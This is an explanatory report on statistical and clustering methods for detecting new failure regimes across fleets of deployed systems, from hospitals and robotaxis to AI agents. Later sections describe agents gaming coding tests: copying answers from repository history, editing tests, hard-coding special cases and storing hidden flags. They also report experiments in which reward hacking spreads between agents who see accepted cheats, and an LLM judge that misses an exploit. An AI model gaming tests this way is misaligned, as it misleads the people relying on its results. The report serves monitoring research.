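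According to Hall and Jin (2008), in *Properties of higher criticism under strong dependence*, when scores are strongly correlated, higher criticism behaves as if it were using only one score from each very large block of data. Methods based on the maximum, or on differences between scores, can then do better. Short-range dependence, in which each score is related only to a few neighbours, makes little difference.

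Correlation can even help detection if its pattern is known. *Innovated higher criticism for detecting sparse signals in correlated noise* (2009) describes how to exploit it. Suppose two neighbouring hospitals have scores that each have a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The difference between the scores has a standard deviation of 0.45, because most of the noise cancels. If one hospital's score shifts by 1 and the other's does not, the difference moves by 2.2 of its standard deviations.

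The e-detector procedure does not require independent systems either, but each L_t must average no more than 1 given everything that has happened so far in all the systems. Two hospitals can be busy on the same day without violating this condition. But if a flu outbreak in one city predicts more patients in the next city a week later, the second hospital's baseline must account for that.

A developer should also check the assumption that scores are normally distributed. If the scores had the same standard deviation but heavier tails, such as those of Student's t with three degrees of freedom, about 31 of the 10,000 would exceed 4 on an ordinary day instead of 0.3, and the second example's 20 offices would not stand out. Donoho and Jin found a milder version of this problem in leukaemia data on 3,571 genes. The probability of so high an HC value by chance was about 0.00005 under the normal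 distribution, but about 0.01 when they estimated it by shuffling the real data. Dandapanthula and Ramdas handle heavy tails by betting only on whether each score is above or below its usual centre, which limits the effect of any single extreme value.

### Comparing systems with their peers and with their past

Subtracting the day's fleet average from every score can remove shared noise. If an outage raises all 10,000 scores by 2, the subtraction removes the increase completely. Donoho and Jin made a similar adjustment to their gene data, rescaling each score using the average and spread of the whole group.

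Comparing systems with their peers can also replace a historical baseline. Ohlsson, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Scalable Anomaly Detection in Large Homogenous Populations*, consider an airline that wants to find the three most suspicious aircraft among 200 without a record of normal behaviour. Testing every possible trio would take about 1.3 million comparisons. Their method fits a model to each aircraft and penalises any difference from a common model, so only aircraft with strong evidence of a difference keep a separate model. A developer could apply the same idea in the first week after a release, when no system has a history yet.

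The method assumes that the normal aircraft behave alike. Hospitals don't, and a small rural one might always look suspicious because it differs from the other 199. That is a good reason to compare each hospital's score with its own past scores before comparing it with other hospitals' scores.

A more serious weakness of peer comparison is that it cannot detect a regime that shifts every score equally. If a regime raises all 10,000 scores by 0.5, the fleet average also rises by 0.5, and subtracting it removes the shift. A comparison with past scores would show the sum rising by 50 standard deviations, or by 15 with a correlation of 0.001 between scores. If the regime instead raises half of the scores by 1, the affected half ends up 0.5 above the average and the unaffected half 0.5 below it, so both look equally unusual. The adjusted scores also always add up to zero, so their sum, which was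 the best statistic for detecting the faint regime in 500 offices, no longer carries any information.

A developer therefore needs both comparisons, and the combination is informative in itself:

| | Differs from its peers | Resembles its peers |
|---|---|---|
| Differs from its own past | A local fault, or a regime that has reached part of the fleet | A change that has reached most of the fleet |
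| Resembles its own past | A long-standing difference, such as a rural hospital | No sign of change |

The top right cell is the hardest to interpret. A pandemic belongs there, but so do an ordinary flu season and a software update sent to everyone overnight. Comparing the data with the same month in earlier years can identify the flu season, and checking the release log can identify the update.

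### The kind of change

Suppose higher criticism raises an alarm, and a few weeks later the e-detectors flag 20 hospitals. The same 20 scores could have come from an early flu season in one region, an unrecorded regime, or 20 unrelated faults in the same month. The statistics above can't distinguish these causes if the scores are the same, so the developer has to go back to the cases behind the scores to find out whether the hospitals have anything in common and whether it matches a known class of shift.

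## Recognising a new class among unexplained cases

To learn what the 20 flagged hospitals have in common, the developer could ask each one which patients no known class explains. A single such patient is weak evidence of a new class, because every hospital has typing errors and rare illnesses, and the list would also include the patient who fell through ice. But these cases are unlikely to resemble one another, so ten unexplained patients with nearly the same readings probably share a cause.

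### Buffers of unexplained cases

Computer scientists have automated this reasoning since at least 2007, in a field called novelty detection in data streams. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) describes an early program, OLINDDA, which stores unfamiliar cases in a queue and periodically clusters them. It then merges each cluster with a similar one on record or adds it as new. Researchers still compare new methods with two later ones, ECSMiner and MINAS, for instance in *Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition* (2026). A "class" in these papers is a category of cases, such as a type of network attack, but a regime can also be new because a new category has appeared.

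For the triage model, the method that de Faria, Carvalho and Gama (2015) present in *MINAS* would work like this:

1. Engineers take labelled training cases and describe each known class by a set of small clusters, usually 100. They store the centre and radius of each.
2. If a new patient falls within the radius of the nearest cluster, the software assigns the patient to that cluster's class. Otherwise it puts the patient in a buffer.
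3. When the buffer is full (2,000 cases in the main experiments), the software divides it into groups, for example by k-means. This algorithm starts with k centres, assigns each case to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its cases, and repeats until the centres settle.
4. The software keeps a group only if it is large and tight. In the main experiments, large meant at least 20 cases. A group is tight if (b − a)/max(a, b) is above zero, where a is the spread of the group and b is the distance from its centre to the nearest known cluster.
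5. If the group's centre lies within a distance T of a known cluster, the group becomes an extension of that class. If it lies further away, it becomes a new class.

Before declaring a new class, MINAS also checks the clusters it set aside because no recent case matched them. Flu cases that reappear in December therefore count as a recurrence.

The threshold T has the same role as the tolerance in the working definition of a novel regime, and it is just as hard to choose. A small T turns minor drift into a series of new classes, and a large T merges new classes into old ones. De Faria and colleagues found that one fixed value worked only for artificial data, so they calculate T from the known clusters. In one version, T is 1.1 times the spread of the nearest cluster.

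ECSMiner, which Masud, Gao and colleagues (2009) present in *Classification and Novel Class Detection in Concept-Drifting Data Streams under Time Constraints*, examines individual neighbours. For each case in the buffer it computes

(D_known − D_new) / max(D_known, D_new).

D_new is the case's average distance to its q nearest neighbours in the buffer, and D_known is its average distance to its q nearest neighbours in the closest known class. A positive score means the case is closer to other unexplained cases than to any known class. ECSMiner declares a new class when more than q cases have positive scores. Several classifiers, each trained on a different stretch of the stream, must all agree, which guards against false discoveries by a classifier that had too little training data.

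A larger q gives more confidence but misses any class with q or fewer cases in the buffer. ECSMiner also cannot separate two new classes that appear at the same time. It marks both as novel and can distinguish them only after someone supplies the true labels, whereas MINAS gives each new group its own number.

Both methods delete old cases from the buffer, because a case that remains there a long time without similar cases arriving is probably noise. This is reasonable for one busy stream, but if a condition is rare, the software may delete the first case before the second arrives.

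### Three hospitals and one buffer

Suppose wildfire smoke drifts over three of the 200 hospitals. Their monitors record each patient's temperature and breathing rate, in standard deviations from the average patient. Ordinary patients average 0 on both measures, while flu patients average 4 for temperature and 3 for breathing rate. Smoke makes people breathe faster but doesn't give them a fever. The table shows invented data for one month of unexplained cases.

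| Hospital | Temperature | Breathing rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 5.0 |
| A | −0.3 | 5.4 |
| A | −9.0 | −2.0 |
| B | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| B | 0.0 | 5.3 |
| B | 0.2 | 14.0 |
| C | −0.2 | 4.7 |
| C | 0.3 | 5.2 |
| C | 7.0 | −1.0 |

Suppose a hospital needs at least five similar cases to declare a new class. Each hospital has two similar smoke cases and one stray (the strays are a severe cold, a typing error and a heatstroke), so none of them can declare one. Waiting doesn't help much. If each hospital keeps cases for 30 days and gets an average of two smoke patients in that time, it will hold five or more only about 5 percent of the time.

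The pooled buffer has nine cases, and six of them form a group centred on (0.05, 5.07). The group's spread is 0.36 and the nearest known centre, flu, is 4.5 away, so the tightness score is (4.5 − 0.36)/4.5 = 0.92. If the flu cluster has a spread of 1.2, T is 1.3. The group passes all three tests and becomes a new class, while the other three cases remain ungrouped. With an average of six smoke patients in 30 days, the pooled buffer holds at least five of them about 71 percent of the time.

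Detecting very rare conditions requires keeping unexplained cases for longer, as well as collecting them from more systems. If a condition arises once every ten days across a fleet of 10,000 systems, a 30-day buffer will hold only three cases of it on average, even if every system contributes. The developer would have to keep unexplained cases for two months to expect six.

Pooling also collects strays. If each hospital has ten a month, scattered evenly over 1,000 regions of the representation, one hospital will rarely have two in the same region. But the buffer for all 200 hospitals will contain 2,000 strays, an average of two per region, and about 53 regions will hold five or more by chance. The developer could raise the minimum size to ten, which would cut these false classes to about one every 21 months. But the six smoke patients and the two strays expected in their region would total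 only eight, so the new class would be missed.

Pooling only the hospitals that the e-detectors have flagged works better. If the three hospitals are among 20 flagged ones, a buffer for those 20 has only 0.2 strays per region, and a chance group of five would appear about once in 37 years. This assumes that strays are independent and did not cause the flags. A faulty interface that sends the same broken record 50 times would produce a large, tight group from a single hospital, so a fleet monitor should count the systems in each group as well as the cases. It should also check the dates, because six patients from one coach crash would be a blip.

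### Category discovery without sharing records

Hospitals may be unwilling or unable to send patient records to a shared buffer. In federated learning, many clients train a model together without exchanging their data, and researchers have studied how such clients can discover a new category. *Federated Generalized Category Discovery* (Pu, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of bird stations around the world that want to find new species but cannot share photographs because their countries' laws differ.

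In their method, each station converts its photographs to embeddings, clusters them, and sends the server only the average and variance of each cluster. The server draws artificial embeddings from those figures and clusters them, so that different stations' clusters of the same species can merge. It sends the combined list back, and the stations use it to improve their embeddings. On all six image collections, the method did better than a baseline in which stations shared only their networks. That baseline had done worse than training on all the photographs in one place, especially for categories that differ only in fine details.

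Isolated clients may also fail to recognise that a case is new. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Category Discovery in Federated Graph Learning*, split a network of linked items into separate pieces and found that models trained on the pieces assigned more items from new categories to known ones, often with high confidence, because cutting the links had left those items with mostly familiar neighbours. Their method gives less weight to unreliable neighbours, and the server then pools and clusters the groups that match no known category. It raised a combined score for known and new categories by 4.86 points on average over earlier methods. Hospital records aren't usually linked in this way, but a local model could similarly file smoke patients under flu, and their records would then never reach a buffer.

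The server also has to decide how many new categories there are. *Task Relevance-Driven Prompt Expansion for Federated Continual Learning* (2026) uses a detector at each client for the initial detection, then pools the average embeddings of the clients' groups and applies DBSCAN, which looks for dense areas and needs no preset number of clusters. *Freeze and Cluster* (2025), which concerns a single learner, divides the data into too many clusters and merges the closest pairs until the remaining gaps exceed a limit learned from known classes. *Gains* (2025) addresses whether a newly joined client has brought a new category or only familiar categories in new surroundings, such as the same diseases imaged by a different scanner.

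Sending summaries can miss rare regimes because each client has to group its cases first. ECSMiner, for example, discards training clusters of fewer than three cases as noise. If each of the three hospitals applied the same rule before sending its summaries, it would drop its two smoke patients, and the server would receive nothing about them. To find such regimes, a fleet monitor probably has to collect embeddings of single unexplained cases, which reveal more about the patients than averages do.

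### Clio

Chatbot conversations have no natural list of known classes to subtract, so Anthropic clusters all of them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe its system in *Clio*. It has five stages:

1. Clio extracts facets, which are attributes of a conversation. Ordinary code counts the number of turns, while a language model identifies the language and summarises what the user wanted.
2. It converts one of the written facets, such as the user's request, into an embedding.
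3. It groups the embeddings by k-means, often into thousands of clusters.
4. A Claude model reads a sample of summaries from each cluster and writes a title and description.
5. Claude arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad subjects down to narrow ones.

An analyst can then browse the result as a map or a tree and colour it by another facet or by how fast each cluster is growing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $49. The choice of facet determines which conversations are grouped together. For example, clustering by topic would separate two fraudsters who use the same trick to sell different products. Tamkin and colleagues found that k-means worked surprisingly well even though there are no clear gaps between types of conversation. This fits Hennig's argument that a grouping can be useful without being the only correct one.

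Researchers tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic chats in 15 languages, covering 20 known subjects. Clio assigned 94 percent to the right subject, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. On a second set about harmful subjects, it reached 84 percent. Claude's tendency to avoid writing such material probably lowered both the quality of the chats and the accuracy. In both tests, Clio formed the narrow clusters and then matched each one to a list of broad subjects that the researchers supplied. The 94 percent result is therefore evidence that narrow clusters rarely mix subjects, but it does not measure how often Clio would reveal a subject that nobody had listed. The subjects were also large, averaging nearly 1,000 chats each.

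The best evidence of discovery comes from real use. Clio produced a large cluster in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that someone was running them together to produce spam, which the rules forbid, and removed them. Another cluster contained sexually explicit role-play from many accounts that all used the same complicated prompt. Some of the networks Clio found used formats that a search for matching text would have missed. These examples don't include a count of the harmless clusters that staff had to examine, so they can't be used to judge how efficient the search was.

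Anthropic also used Clio when it expected unfamiliar problems. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer desktop, and ran Clio on a large sample of conversations that used this ability. The safety team used the results to refine its safeguards and act against some accounts. In the months before the 2024 US elections, Claude picked out conversations about American politics and voting, and Clio then clustered them. Most of the political activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules already prohibited. Anthropic did not report a new kind of harm in either case, so these examples show how to look for unknown problems but are weaker evidence that the method finds them.

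Selecting the conversations first makes smaller patterns visible. The $49 estimate assumes 1,000 clusters of 100 conversations each. K-means assigns every conversation to a cluster, so five related cases of misuse among 100,000 conversations would probably be a small minority in a cluster about something else, and its title would not mention them. If the analyst first narrowed the sample to 1,000 conversations, the same five could form their own cluster.

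A single case can never establish a new class. Tamkin and colleagues state that Clio is not useful for rare events, however serious, and that it cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. The minimum cluster sizes that protect users' privacy also hide rare behaviours, although Anthropic drops these minimums for safety investigations.

### Hodoscope

By 2026 investigators had several tools for reading the transcripts of AI agents in bulk. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) point out in *Hodoscope* that two of them, Docent and the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect Scout, require the investigator to have a behaviour in mind. Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts also targeted a chosen behaviour, since it looked for signs of internet access. The Hodoscope tool is for the earlier step of finding out which behaviours to search for.

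It relies on comparison. If a model has found a way to cheat on a test, then its actions should include some that other models rarely take. The user chooses the groups, for instance several models on the same test, and Hodoscope does the following:

1. It splits each agent's transcript into single actions, such as one command and its result.
2. A language model summarises what each action did and why, in about ten words each, and leaves out names of files and libraries. A command that prints lines 360 to 380 of a particular file becomes "read a range of lines from a source file".
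3. It converts the summaries to embeddings and arranges them on a flat map, with similar actions close together.
4. At each point p on the map, it computes the difference in density between a group g and the other groups:

Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − (1/(K − 1)) Σ f_h(p)

Here f_g(p) is the density of group g's actions at p, K is the number of groups, and the sum covers every group h other than g. Suppose an area of the map contains 17 percent of one model's actions, 1 percent of a second model's and 3 percent of a third's. The first model's difference for the whole area is 17 − (1 + 3)/2 = 15 percentage points. Hodoscope colours areas with a high difference red, and a person reads a few actions from each red area to decide whether they are harmless. Hodoscope can also suggest a reading order that favours high differences but spreads the choices over the map.

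Zhong and colleagues ran Hodoscope on results from Commit0, a test in which an agent has to rewrite code removed from a software library. For the model MiniMax-M2.5, the map had a red area of commands that look through a project's past versions. The test's organisers had left those versions in place, so the agent could find and copy the original code. Nobody had reported this flaw before.

After the organisers fixed the test, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0 to 18.8 percent, and its average running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds. Four other models each lost about 12.5 points. All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests the test had 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 solved three tasks instead of eight, and the others each solved two fewer, so chance may explain part of the smaller drops.

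Hodoscope also found two known problems. In one, the model iQuest-Coder-V1 had read future corrections from a project's history. These actions formed a cluster of only 79 out of 4,006. In the other, GPT-5 received coding tasks that it could pass only by cheating. A map comparing its work on these tasks with its work on the ordinary versions showed separate clusters for editing the tests, adding special cases to the code, and storing hidden flags.

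For each problem, Zhong and colleagues measured how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first clear example. In Hodoscope's order the averages were 1 for Commit0, 3 for iQuest and 4 for GPT-5. In random order they were 6, 29 and 91, so Hodoscope reduced the reading by a factor of 6 to 23. The summaries mattered most for iQuest, where removing them raised the average from 3 to 31. Cheaper language models did about as well as the default ones.

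Leaving names out of the summaries can hide what failures have in common, and these tests would not detect that problem. If a coding agent's failures all involve one version of one library, for example, the summaries omit the name that links them. A reviewer can still read the original commands, but they may be scattered across the map. A fleet monitor might therefore need two maps, one organised by type of action and one by surroundings.

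### Cohesion and difference

MINAS and ECSMiner check whether unexplained cases lie close together (cohesion), while Hodoscope checks for a difference between groups. Zhong and colleagues' experiments give some evidence of how much each signal contributes.

The researchers tried a method that ranked each action by how badly it fitted the clusters of the other groups, without checking whether there were similar actions in its own group. This is close to searching for cases that fit nothing. Reviewers would have needed to read 4 actions for Commit0, 20 for GPT-5 and 87 for iQuest. The iQuest result is worse than random order, even though the researchers had used the right answers to choose the method's settings. Many actions are odd for no interesting reason, and they crowd out the ones that form a pattern.

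They also tried Hodoscope without the comparison, so it favoured actions common within the suspect group. The averages for Commit0 (1) and iQuest (4) were about as good as the full version's, but the average for GPT-5 was 62. Editing the tests made up only about 1 percent of GPT-5's actions, so without the ordinary tasks for comparison, its routine work dominated the ranking.

The two signals also fail in different situations. Hospital B's patients had familiar complaints in an unfamiliar mix. Each patient is ordinary, so there would be no unexplained cases to cluster, but a comparison with other hospitals or with earlier months would detect the change. Hodoscope has the same weakness as comparing hospitals' scores with those of their peers. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the density difference fades when a behaviour is equally common in every group. If all the models on Commit0 had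 copied old code equally often, the area would not have turned red.

The remedy is also the same, because the formula can group actions by date instead of by system, such as this month's and last year's. Zhong and colleagues compared models and types of task, not customers or dates, so the table is an inference from how the methods work.

| New regime | Clustering unexplained cases | Comparing systems | Comparing dates |
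|---|---|---|---|
| A few smoke patients in each of three hospitals | Yes, if pooled | Only with enough cases | Only with enough cases |
| Familiar complaints in a new mix at one hospital | No | Yes | Yes |
| A new illness, equally common everywhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| A fault in every system since its first day | Only if the baseline comes from before release | No | No |
| One serious event | No | No | No |

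The fourth row is the most worrying for a developer, because a fault that every copy of a model has had since release looks like normal behaviour. An older version of the model, or a different model on the same tasks, can serve as the comparison group. But if the older version has the same fault, comparing against it won't reveal the problem.

None of the clustering tools has a guarantee like those of the e-detectors. Zhong and colleagues describe the density difference as a visual guide, not a statistical test, and Tamkin and colleagues treat Clio's clusters as leads for investigation. Any large collection has some distinctive clusters, and most are harmless, such as one that reflects a model's preference for a different way of debugging. A developer can use pooled statistics to decide when and where to look, then examine the clusters to see what is there.

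### From a new class to an ordinary alarm

A class is much easier to detect once the developer has identified it. In the smoke example, each hospital has 0.01 strays a month in any one region of the representation. Before the discovery, two similar cases in one hospital were weak evidence, because about ten such pairs would occur by chance each month across 200 hospitals and 1,000 regions. Now the monitors have to watch only one region, where a chance pair would occur about once in eight years across the whole fleet. Two smoke patients at a fourth hospital are therefore enough for an alarm, although that hospital could never have discovered the class alone.

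The developer can also use the recorded cases to estimate f1, the distribution after the change, for the CUSUM. It can then look for the same class in old data, as Anthropic did with its test runs after OpenAI described what to look for.

Clio has improved monitors in a similar way. For each cluster, Tamkin and colleagues compared how concerning the conversations looked to Claude with how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged them. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, and the disagreements revealed specific errors. The classifiers wrongly flagged job applications, probably because they contain so much personal information, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They often missed sexually explicit text when the user asked for a translation. Engineers can fix specific errors like these much more easily than they can act on a general report that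 the classifier makes mistakes.

A language model that serves as a judge may also need to be told what to look for. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 the command with which an agent had looked up the answer in a project's history. The model rated the behaviour as not suspicious and described it as "a routine investigation step". When they added a description of the known exploit, it recognised the problem. The test covered only one command and one judge, and the first answer was understandable, since programmers run the same command every day for good reasons and it was suspicious here only because the agent was looking for the answer.

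A larger experiment had mixed results. Zhong and colleagues asked four models to detect cheating in full transcripts of the coding tasks, first with a careful general prompt and then with six examples that Hodoscope had helped them find. The table gives each model's AUROC, the ranking measure used for the chest X-ray models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Judge | General prompt | With six examples |
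|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.619 | 0.684 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.679 | 0.712 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.905 | 0.907 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, with extended reasoning | 0.967 | 0.926 |

The examples helped the two weakest judges and harmed the strongest. At a threshold that misclassified 5 percent of honest agents as cheating, GPT-5.4-mini caught 86 percent of cheating without the examples and only 58 percent with them. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the examples may have made it focus on particular tricks and reason less broadly. They did not test other numbers or choices of examples, so a better selection might do less harm. Until someone finds one, a developer with a strong judge could keep the general prompt and also run a separate, narrow check for the new class.

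MINAS automatically adds each new group to its model and then treats similar cases as explained. This is risky for a safety monitor, because a harmful pattern would stop attracting attention as soon as the software labelled it. The developer can avoid this by keeping new classes on a separate list until someone has examined them.

### AI agents that watch telemetry

A newer approach skips explicit clustering and asks an AI agent to look for anything strange. Congdon (2026), in *Agentic Monitoring*, quotes an Anthropic engineering post on how one team monitors its software for storing and merging code. The team gave each component its own Claude, with access to that component's logs and telemetry (the measurements that running software sends out). It reports that these agents, which it calls "superfans", "can detect subtle and novel issues" that make its traditional alerts look one-dimensional.

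Unlike a fixed list of alarms, such an agent can write a new query when a chart looks odd, read the code that changed that morning, and investigate several explanations at once. Congdon, a software engineer, built a prototype that detected faults in systems Congdon did not understand at all. But neither account gives a rate of missed problems or false alarms, and the agents were monitoring software infrastructure. Monitoring other AI models may be harder, because a harmful action can look as routine as the command that Claude Opus 4.6 passed over.

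Congdon also found a better design than having an agent watch continuously. In the prototype, one agent reads a service's code and writes a monitoring plan, ordinary software carries out the plan, and another agent investigates any alarms. This gave cleaner signals and used far fewer tokens. However, the software checks only what the plan covers, so the second agent may never investigate a problem that the first did not foresee.

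Each of Anthropic's superfans watches one component. Similarly, an agent assigned to a single hospital would see only two patients who breathe fast without a fever. Even if it found them strange, it could not know about the other four. The fleet's developer could have another agent read everything the others had found odd. Those reports would in effect be a pooled buffer written in ordinary language.

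## Regimes that arise only from many systems together

Pooling odd cases helps only if someone has recognized at least one of them as odd. Suppose each of 1,000 self-driving taxis calls a remote helper in 1 percent of all minutes, or about 14 times a day. The calls are normally spread across the day, so the helpers get about ten a minute. Then something changes, and all 1,000 cars call during the same 14 minutes each day and at no other time, so the helpers get 1,000 calls a minute during that period. Each car still makes about 14 calls a day. If its monitor sends the developer one daily score for the number of calls, that score is normal, and so are the sum, the maximum and the higher criticism value of all 1,000 scores.

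A collective regime is visible only in the joint behaviour of many systems, each of which may look normal. The Gradient Institute (2025) similarly warns that a group of individually safe agents is not necessarily safe.

The working definition of a novel regime covers regimes that arise only from many systems together if its distributions describe several systems at the same moment. Suppose two agents, A and B, share a database, and each writes to it in half of all minutes.

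| | Both write | Only A writes | Only B writes | Neither writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Now | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Each agent still writes in 50 percent of minutes, so its own data have not changed. But the joint distributions in the two rows are 50 percentage points apart in total variation distance. A regime is collective if each system's own distribution stays within a tolerance ε of some blend of its own recorded distributions, while the joint distribution is more than ε from every blend of recorded joint distributions.

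No formula for combining the taxis' daily scores can reveal their new regime, because the scores contain no information about timing. A developer who collects the time of each call can find the regime by counting calls per minute. Correlation between systems weakens a pooled sum, but here it is what the developer needs to detect. With 1,000 systems, nobody can estimate the whole joint distribution, because even if each system is only on or off, there are 2^1000 combinations. The developer has to choose a few features of the distribution to measure, and real failures give some idea of which ones matter.

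### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had prepared its cars for this. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and occasionally request a check to confirm that they are making the safest choice.

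Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. But the outage caused a spike in confirmation requests, which created a backlog. Some cars waited for a reply on streets that were already jammed, adding to the congestion. City officials were urging residents to stay off the streets, so Waymo paused its service, had the cars pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves. Service resumed a day later, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*.

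Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution during its early deployment and reports that they worked well in smaller outages. Dark signals, the four-way-stop rule and the confirmation requests were therefore all familiar, and only the number of simultaneous requests was new. In response, Waymo updated the whole fleet to give cars information about regional outages, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively.

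It is unclear how much the backlog contributed to the gridlock. Waymo blames the congestion mainly on the scale of the outage and the number of disabled lights, and does not say how many requests there were or how long they were delayed. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith considers other explanations, such as a failure of the mobile network or cars that rejected the advice they received. He also suggests that when requests exceed capacity, managing the queue badly can make delays grow beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause. Pictures from that day show some robotaxis blocking others, so staff might have had to free certain cars first. Smith points out that this is difficult if the company's software treats each car as independent.

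### A queue with no unusual car

Suppose 1,000 cars each cross 30 dark signals an hour and ask a helper for confirmation at 5 percent of them, making 1,500 requests an hour. If each request takes two minutes, 40 helpers can answer only 1,200 an hour. After an hour, 300 cars are stopped, waiting for an answer, although each car still asks at 5 percent of dark signals, as it always has.

| Cars in the outage | Requests per car per hour | Total requests per hour | Unanswered after an hour |
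|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.5 | 600 | Few or none |
| 700 | 1.5 | 1,050 | Few or none |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 1,500 | 300 |
| 1,300 | 1.5 | 1,950 | 750 |

A car's own monitor would detect the power cut, because 30 dark signals an hour is far more than usual. But until the delays begin, its record is the same in a fleet of 700 as in a fleet of 1,000, so no one can tell from it whether the outage will pass smoothly or leave hundreds of cars stuck.

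The figure of 300 holds only if requests keep arriving at the same rate, but a waiting car crosses no signals and makes no new requests. If nothing else changed, the queue would level off at 200 cars, because the other 800 make 1,200 requests an hour, as many as the helpers can handle. But stopped cars also block others. If each stopped car leads the cars stuck behind it to make a total of 1.5 extra requests an hour, the two effects cancel and the queue grows by 300 an hour. If they make more than that, the queue grows faster and faster.

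Each car's monitor would detect the problem only once waits became long. With 300 cars in the queue, a new request takes 15 minutes to reach a helper. A monitor that compares total requests with capacity could raise an alarm much sooner. In the first ten minutes, about 250 requests arrive and the helpers can answer 200, so the wait is still only two and a half minutes. If the true rate were only 1,200 an hour, which the helpers could handle, 250 or more requests would arrive in fewer than one in a thousand ten-minute periods. The minimum time in the working definition therefore has to be minutes here, though it could be days or weeks for a change in a hospital's patients.

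The remedy also depends on the total. Reducing the request rate from 5 to 3 percent would cut the total to 900 an hour but would leave more decisions unconfirmed. Hiring ten more helpers would raise capacity to 1,500 an hour, which leaves no slack.

### Shared fault, shared environment and interaction

When many cars in a fleet stop at once, the cause may be a shared fault, a shared environment or an interaction between the cars. It helps to ask whether a car would still have stopped if it had been the only one in the fleet. It would have stopped anywhere if the cause was a fault, and in that place if the cause was the environment, but it would have kept going if the cause was an interaction.

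Robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on roads in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, most likely because of a shared fault. From 8:57 p.m., people reported that the cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars stopped, and local media reported that some passengers were trapped for nearly two hours. Police attributed the outage to a "system failure" that was still under investigation, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

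Neither Baidu nor the government has given a more specific cause. The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) found no public details of the cause in July, and FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) found none in September, after service had resumed in parts of the city. Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026) reports that an automated message in one car cited a "network issue". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's central system than had their driving software fail. If so, a single car that lost the same connection would also have stopped.

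Waymo's cars shared an environment during the San Francisco floods of 18 November 2026. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets. One of them blocked the junction of Oak and Cole Streets, according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (The Machine Record). A lone car would probably have stopped there too. Waymo had followed the storm and reduced its fleet before it paused the service at about 11 a.m. Five days later, it paused service before the next storm arrived, according to *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (ABC News, 2026). Weather forecasts can therefore give operators a warning that is absent from the cars' own data.

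The gridlock of 4 July 2026 is harder to classify. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) describes how dozens of Waymo cars stalled in heavy traffic after fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge, and how crews had to tow several that ran out of charge. A single car could have run out of charge in the same jam, but each car that did may have lengthened the jam and drained the batteries of others, which would be an interaction.

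| Event | Likely cause | Would a lone car have stopped? |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco power cut, December 2025 | Shared environment, then interaction | At most briefly, for a confirmation |
| Wuhan, March 2026 | Shared fault, not officially confirmed | Yes, if it had the same fault |
| San Francisco fireworks, July 2026 | Shared environment, perhaps interaction | Yes, if the jam lasted long enough |
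| San Francisco floods, November 2026 | Shared environment | Yes, at a flooded junction |

Pooled scores detect shared faults and shared environments well, because many cars then have abnormal scores at once. They may also detect the event that triggers an interaction, such as a power cut, but they do not measure whether the fleet can cope with it.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents can interact more directly than cars because they read one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that tested whether reward hacking can spread this way. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

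Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed that test. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing special cases for them, and required agents to stop and explain if the task was impossible. A cheating agent typically wrote code that returned the wrong answer for the faulty test's input. Most experiments used the model gpt-5.6-luna.

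When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent of those that had seen only honest work. This comparison may exaggerate the effect, because teams with no cheats on record may have had problems that were harder to cheat on. Vaid avoided this difficulty in a controlled experiment by choosing how many accepted cheats each agent would see.

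| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

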